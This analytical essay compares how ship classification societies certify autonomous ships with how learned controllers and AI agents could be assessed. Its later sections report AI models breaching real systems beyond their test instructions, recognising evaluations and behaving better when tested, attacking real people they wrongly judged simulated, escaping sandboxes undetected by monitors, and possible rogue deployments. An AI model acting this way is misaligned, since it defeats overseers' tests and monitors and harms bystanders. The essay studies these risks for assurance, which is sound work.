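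France sued ABS separately over the same spill. In 2019 the Cour de cassation ruled that a society can claim the flag state's immunity for statutory certification but not for classification, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The ruling let France pursue its claim about ABS's class surveys. Under the same rule, a society could face lawsuits in France over an autonomous ship's autonomy notation but could still claim immunity for the ship's MASS Safety Certificate.

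European law may now give classification societies less protection from lawsuits, even for statutory work. The *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry that RINA had classed and certified, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that survivors and victims' families could sue RINA in Italy, as reported in Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel may be brought to justice*.

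### What Europe changed

Regulation 391/2009 requires the European Commission to assess, at least once every two years, every classification society that member states authorise. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) carries out the inspections. Inspectors can visit a society's offices and board randomly chosen ships, and no contract may restrict their access to the information they need. The Commission can order a society to correct its failings, fine it up to 5 percent of its average turnover from work covered by the regulation, and withdraw its recognition.

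The societies also had to set up an independent body to audit their quality systems and report the findings to flag states and the Commission. IACS separately makes an audited quality system a condition of membership. These audits can show whether a society trains its surveyors and supervises their work, but not whether a particular surveyor should have rejected a particular ship.

Other provisions stop owners from switching classification societies to escape repairs. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete history. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has completed every overdue survey and repair that the old one demanded. If a ship switches societies for safety reasons, the flag administration must have a chance to decide whether the ship needs a full inspection.

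These provisions apply only when a ship already classed by one society moves to another. Suppose a society tells the developer of a learned planner that its tests are inadequate, and the developer takes the planner to another society before it is installed on any ship. The transfer rules do not require the first society to pass on its objections, so the second may never learn of them. Flag administrations could close this gap by asking every applicant to disclose earlier applications and their outcomes.

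### Whether some societies are stricter than others

Most of the data come from port state control, in which a country inspects foreign ships in its ports and detains those with serious defects. The figures below are from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Recognised organisation performance* for 2021 and the authority's table for 2020.

| Society | Detentions per inspection, 2020 | Detentions per inspection, 2021 | Both years |
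|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 20 of 420 (4.8%) | 18 of 384 (4.7%) | 4.7% |
| Bureau Veritas | 17 of 277 (6.1%) | 25 of 267 (9.4%) | 7.7% |
| China Classification Society | 11 of 151 (7.3%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) | 5.6% |

Four fewer detentions moved the Chinese society from the worst of the three to the best. Over both years, the rate for Bureau Veritas was 3.0 percentage points higher than for ABS, but with so few detentions the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 5.7 points. The societies may also class ships of different ages and types, so the gap is poor evidence that ABS is stricter.

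The gap between IACS members and other societies is larger. Bulk carriers classed by IACS members averaged 1.69 defects per inspection, against 4.31 for the rest, according to MarineLink's *INTERCARGO Members Perform Well on Deficiencies* (2023). Some of this difference may be because careful owners choose well-known societies.

Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, analysed 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents. She found that a ship's classification society helps to predict whether the ship is substandard. But differences in the chance of detention mostly reflected which country inspected the ship and how that country treated defects, not necessarily the society. A ranking based on raw detention rates therefore partly measures where a society's ships trade.

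Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years and found that those in worse condition were more likely to change classification society. Their owners may have been looking for a more lenient society, or strict societies may have driven bad ships away. Either would mean that societies differ in strictness. Owners may also have switched to attract fewer port inspections, since inspectors consider a ship's society when choosing which ships to board.

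Detentions are also an imperfect guide to accidents. TradeWinds reports that more than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all ships went uninspected. Researchers estimated that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

None of these studies measures how often societies refuse new technology. That would require a count of applications, rejections and withdrawals, and no society appears to publish one.

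### The case for trusting the societies

A society's certificates are valuable only while insurers, charterers and ports trust them. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* explains that port authorities publish rankings of the societies, and the Liberian Registry's *Recognized Organizations* announces a similar ranking for Liberian-flagged ships. Inspectors use a ship's society to decide which ships to inspect, so a society's poor record can bring its customers more inspections. An owner who wants cheap insurance and few delays therefore has a reason to avoid the most lenient society.

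Port authorities also attribute few detentions to classification societies. From 2011 to 2013, authorities in the Asia-Pacific region inspected ships classed by ClassNK 28,105 times and detained 1,005, but held ClassNK responsible for only 46 of the detentions, according to Seatrade Maritime. The low count partly reflects how authorities assign responsibility. TRACECA's *Influence of ROs* points out that every detention counts against the flag state, whereas a 90-day rule applies to societies. Such a rule generally clears a society if it last surveyed the ship too long before the detention.

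Societies have also had more than two centuries to learn from losses, and they share much of what they learn through common rules. Competition can even correct excessive caution. Lloyd's Register was slow to accept steel hulls, and competition from the rival register in Liverpool may have corrected this.

Concern for reputation is a good safeguard for ordinary ships, where thousands of inspections a year can expose a careless society. But it did not prevent the disasters of the *Erika*, classed by RINA, and the *Prestige*, classed by ABS, and both societies remain in business. A society's reputation suffers only after outsiders have discovered its mistake and traced it to the certificate.

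### What changes with machine learning

A surveyor who measures corroded steel can compare the result with a published minimum thickness. To please a customer whose steel is too thin, the surveyor has to skip the measurement or ignore the result, and investigators may find out later. With a learned planner, the society and the developer agree on most of the pass marks before the tests. Commercial pressure could therefore influence the standard itself, because the society can accept an easy set of encounters or a low pass mark without breaking any rule or falsifying a result.

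The developer also controls most of the evidence. It has the training data, the simulator and the records of failed versions, and it often employs the people who understand them best. A society can demand documents, as ABS and Bureau Veritas do, but it may not know what is missing. It could rely less on the developer's evidence by running its own tests on encounters the developer has never seen.

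To assess a learned controller, a classification society needs specialists in machine learning, whom developers also want to hire. European law requires surveyors to have extensive knowledge of the type of ship they inspect, but sets no specific requirement for machine learning. The European Commission can limit a society's recognition to the types of ship that match its proven expertise, and could therefore keep a society without such specialists from certifying autonomous ships for member states.

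A society as a whole rarely depends on one customer, but its autonomy department might. If two or three developers supply most of the department's work, its managers have a strong reason to keep them, even though the society easily meets the European limit on revenue from a single company.

Confidentiality makes this harder to check. The same European regulation forbids societies and their staff to disclose commercially relevant data obtained while inspecting ships under construction or repair. A society must publish overdue surveys and suspensions of class, but not the test results behind an autonomy notation. Commission inspectors can demand the information they need to assess a society. Insurers, crews of other ships and independent researchers have no such right, and the press releases they can read may be nearly identical whether a society is lenient or strict.

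Investigators would also find it harder to assign blame after an accident. Experts could judge from the *Erika*'s corrosion what RINA should have noticed. To judge a learned planner after a collision, they would need its weights, the sensor data, the original test records and an accepted standard for how much testing was enough. Without that standard, a society could argue that it had tested as much as its competitors, an argument that helped ABS in New York.

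### How the societies describe their new role

Yongsok Lee, chief executive of the Korean Register, told Fuhrmann that classification societies are changing from a "technical gatekeeper" into a "proactive technical partner" throughout a ship's life. The Korean Register is working with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency on ways to verify AI-based observation systems for unmanned vessels. Patrick Ryan of ABS describes testing control systems and decision-making algorithms in simulation before a vessel goes to sea. The Korean Register also acknowledges that shipbuilding will need people who combine naval architecture with software engineering and data science.

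A society that sees a planner during design can ask for better data or a separate backup controller while changes are still cheap, and it gains expertise that it could not easily get from documents. But its engineers may find it hard to reject a design they have spent two years improving, and a refusal would imply that their own advice had failed. Joint work on test methods with a government agency carries less of this risk than joint development with the firm that will apply for approval.

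In an interview with the Greek magazine Naftika Chronika, ABS says its surveyors' mission is still to apply "independent technical judgment". It expects authorities to demand robust evidence that autonomous ships can handle failures at least as safely as conventional ones. Neither interview explains how a society would separate the staff who help a developer from those who decide on the developer's application, or who would protect an assessor whose refusal lost the society a major customer.

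A flag administration could provide some of that protection. It could require a different team to make the final decision, and have its own experts repeat a sample of the tests. It could also require the developer to publish the number of encounters tested, the failures and the pass marks as a condition of the ship's certificate. The European confidentiality rule would allow this because it binds the society, not the developer, and the developer could publish these results without revealing its weights or training data.

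## Would the method work for certifying learned AI agents outside shipping?

Developers in aviation and road transport also want approval for trained controllers with little service history. An aircraft or a car has a position, a speed and a few controls, much like the small cargo ship. Software agents built on language models are harder to compare with a ship because they have no physical surroundings to limit them. But companies already let them write code, send messages and spend money.

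### Aircraft and self-driving cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its method learning assurance. It developed the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020, expanded it in a 2024 concept paper, and began consulting on formal guidance in November 2025. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They cannot do this with a neural network's weights, so EASA has the applicant trace the data instead. The applicant has to describe the component's design domain in measurable terms, show that the training and test data cover it, and show that the network still performs properly after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.

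The concept paper also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the examples it has already seen. None of the maritime texts asks for one. A classical bound puts the gap at roughly √(W/n), where W is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights, a gap of one percentage point would take 13,000/0.01², or 130 million, examples. A separate test set gives a much tighter result. To be 90 percent confident that the true error rate is at most one point above the measured one, an applicant needs

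n = ln(10) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 11,500

independent test examples, whatever the size of the network. Both formulas assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as the data.

The maritime texts go further than EASA's concept paper in other respects. The paper covers systems that assist a person or share work with one, and leaves more advanced automation and reinforcement learning for later. Bureau Veritas already has requirements for reinforcement learning. IMO's sequence from degraded state to fallback state to contingency plan is also more useful for a vehicle that may have nobody on board.

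UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, and an independent assessor must check it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. This partly addresses the risk that a team will forget a failure mode. DNV's guidance on AI also uses claims and evidence, but it has no comparable lists for ships.

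UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. If the case for the cargo ship claimed that its detector finds ferries at two miles, the indicator would be the number of ferries it first detected at less than two miles. The maritime texts call for monitoring but do not tie each measurement to a claim. But UL 4600 sets no pass marks for road tests and gives governments no role. Shipping has surveyors who witness tests, and certificates that expire and that a government can withdraw.

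The method therefore works about as well for cars and aircraft as for ships, and has the same weaknesses when the controller is learned. In *Trust & Safety*, part of an Australian robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) pointed out that developers often make robots safe by keeping people away from them, for instance by testing drones indoors behind nets. Such barriers protect people even if the controller is poor. They also expected frequent software updates to make traditional certification before sale impractical, and suggested continuous automated checks.

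### Two agents for one shop

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and lets it carry out a task in many steps. Bureau Veritas excludes language models from its guidance, so an assessor would have to start from the general procedure.

Suppose an online shop wants two agents. One reads customers' complaints and may issue refunds of up to €100. The other has open access to the company's email, files, source code and payments, and does whatever the staff ask. The method suits the refund agent much better.

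| Element of the method | Refund agent | Agent with open access |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification basis | Transfers | Fails, except for named tasks |
| Bounded operating domain | Transfers with changes | Fails |
| Failure modes | Transfers with changes | Fails as a complete list |
| Representative tests | Transfers with changes | Fails for the worst behaviour |
| Staged approval | Transfers | Transfers with changes |
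| Survey in service | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes |
| Incident reporting | Transfers | Transfers with changes |
| Insurance | Transfers | Fails for the largest losses |

The shop can write a qualification basis for the refund agent much as an engineer would for a valve. The agent might have to follow the refund policy, answer within a minute, and make a wrong payment in fewer than one case in 100. Staff who know the policy can mark each decision right or wrong, whereas no one can do this for many manoeuvres under the COLREGs. The second agent is meant to do whatever the staff ask, and no one can test that as a requirement. The shop could qualify it for named tasks, such as sorting invoices, but it would still be able to do tasks it wasn't qualified for.

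A ship's design domain consists of conditions that instruments can measure, such as visibility. The refund agent's inputs can't be limited in this way because customers can type anything, so the shop has to limit what the agent can do. Ordinary payment software, outside the language model, can reject any refund above €100. That limit is not enough, because 10,000 refunds of €100 would cost €1 million. With a further cap of €5,000 a day and a weekly review by staff, the shop can lose at most €35,000 (7 × €5,000) between reviews. An assessor can check the payment software without understanding the model. These limits protect only money, though, and the agent could still send one customer's address to another.

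The agent with open access has no similar cap. It could find a password in an email and use it to enter a system that nobody meant it to access. Written instructions are a poor substitute for a technical barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected.

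For the refund agent, STPA would produce a manageable list of unsafe actions, including paying the wrong person, paying twice and refusing a valid claim. The main difference is that some customers will try to cause these failures. One of them may find wording that reliably gets an undeserved refund and post it online, so a failure rate measured on last year's complaints could be out of date within a day.

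For a powerful agent, the list also has to include deliberate subversion, in which a model works against its developers' safeguards. Engineers do not have to consider this when they assess a valve. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

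OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases, and the four claims would fit well into a safety case. Setting them out that way shows how they depend on each other. For example, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if the reasoning behind subversion were not detectable.

### When a model can recognise a test

A test is useful only if the item behaves the same way in service under the same conditions. Engineers seldom state this assumption for hardware because it is obvious that a valve body does not respond to a surveyor's presence.

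Software has violated this assumption before. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them. This came to light in 2015, after researchers measured cars on the road. Investigators could eventually find the deception in the code because engineers had written it there. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it, and its code doesn't show how it will behave in each.

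*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes the trend. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

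A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a measurement that comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of them, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. As cheema points out, the figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

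*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. In a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the researcher added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and the author calls it very tentative.

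A calculation shows what this could do to an approval. Suppose an agent misbehaves in service with probability p, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96 percent of tests. This is a deliberately bad case, since AISI's 96 percent counts runs in which the model merely considered the question. The chance of seeing misbehaviour in any one test is then 0.04p. If the agent passes 230 tests, the number that would ordinarily show 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, the assessor can conclude only that

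0.04p ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 0.25

The same clean record that would support a failure rate of 1 percent for a valve supports a rate no lower than 25 percent for this agent. More tests of the same kind help slowly, because 24 out of 25 are wasted.

Experts can also disagree about whether an improvement is real. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than newer models. They disagree on whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect the evaluation. A classification society retesting a redesigned valve doesn't have this problem, because a valve can't detect a test.

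A model can also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This is sensible, because an agent that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are unreal is dangerous if its judgement is poor.

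The obvious remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from service, for example by replaying real tasks. This is easy for the refund agent, because the shop can mix invented complaints with real ones. For more powerful agents, realism conflicts with safety. AISI had given its agents internet access to copy the tools of a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests after the incident, then resumed most of its testing with tighter controls on access. These controls protect bystanders but may make it easier for a model to recognise a test.

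### Watching the agent in service

If tests are a weaker guide, the assessor has to rely more on monitoring after the tests. Companies often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning and raise alerts. In the simplest case, this resembles the monitor around a learned planner, except that this monitor is usually learned too.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is of little use for steps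 the agent doesn't need to write down.

AISI also instructed models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. It tested a version of Mythos 5.2 that it received early, with the safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of the total (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring is still worth having, but an assessor can't treat it as an independent safeguard with a fixed success rate.

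The survey transfers well, though in a different form. A surveyor sees only a sample of a ship, but software can record every action an agent takes. The shop could check the refund agent's decisions daily against complaints and disputed payments, which supply many of the correct answers. It would also need to control which model the agent uses. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the shop has a new agent and can no longer learn much about it from its existing records. A contract could require the supplier to keep the approved version available and announce changes in advance.

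With full records, a developer can also find incidents long after they happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases of unauthorised access. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

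No dynamic positioning operator could search its history this thoroughly. But Anthropic decided where to look and what counted as serious, and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the models under investigation. Incident reporting will transfer fully to AI agents only if someone outside the company can check such a search. The outside assessment did help, because preparing for it exposed the gap.

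### Approval has to start before the product exists

Staged approval is simple for the refund agent. The shop can first let it draft refunds for staff to approve, then let it pay refunds of up to €20, and later raise the limit to €100. Each stage provides data on real customers before the shop takes a bigger risk, much as a provisional certificate does for a ship with a crew on board.

A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still in training or when only the developer's own staff use it, whereas a ship can't collide with anything while it is still a set of drawings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks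 depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives another reason to start early. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. For models like these, the equivalent of approval in principle would have to come before a large training run, and each later stage would need its own conditions.

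### Insurers and licensed private assessors

Ship classification began with insurers. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, who work on insurance for AI agents, argues that insurers could play the same role for AI by pricing the risk, requiring standards and paying for audits. This could work for the refund agent, because the most money it can lose is known and the shop will soon have a record of claims.

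The difficulty with the second agent is that many companies may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely receive more than 120. If all the losses come from one flaw in a shared model, it will receive no claims in most years, but 10,000 in about one year in 100. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer needs more than 80 times as much money in reserve. An insurer could limit its payout, but the public would then bear the rest of the loss.

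A second proposal resembles shipping's use of recognised organisations. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators could develop technical methods faster than a ministry, and the government could revoke the licence of any that was too lenient.

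Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested the idea in 2023 with a mathematical model of companies and regulators that copy successful strategies. They warn that it is easy to choose the wrong incentives. If regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adapt to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators lose the motive to improve. Bova and his colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. Someone else then has to discover what the regulator missed, which happened with the *Erika* and the *Prestige* only after the ships were wrecked.

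### Assessors inside the AI companies

Current practice is less formal than either proposal. Since October 2026, six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms of three of these arrangements are detailed enough to compare.

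| Assessor | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools close to those of the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
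| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models used only internally |

The embedded team's right to publish is an advance on earlier practice. METR's earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that the company has no such veto over the embedded team.

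The right to redact can still leave readers with little to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the gaps they left. Readers of a class notation usually don't learn whether evidence was withheld or what gaps that left.

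METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The disagreement is modest, but classification societies' press releases about autonomous ships contain nothing comparable.

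OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

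Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Access to employees matters because an assessor may learn from an engineer that a document is missing.

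Paying evaluators raises the same questions as in shipping. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic considers pooled or government funding preferable. It acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

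The harshest criticism comes from SE Gyges, whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially and financially, that it is too small at about 35 employees, and that Anthropic could stop anything it does. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges wrote before the October terms, and METR's published disagreement is some evidence that it can act independently. Gyges is still right that Anthropic could stop METR's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

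Despite its conflicts of interest, a classification society has more power than any of these assessors, because a ship that loses class generally loses its statutory certificates too. No certificate depends on what METR, Apollo or Transluce conclude. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can decide what to do about them. AISI wants to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.
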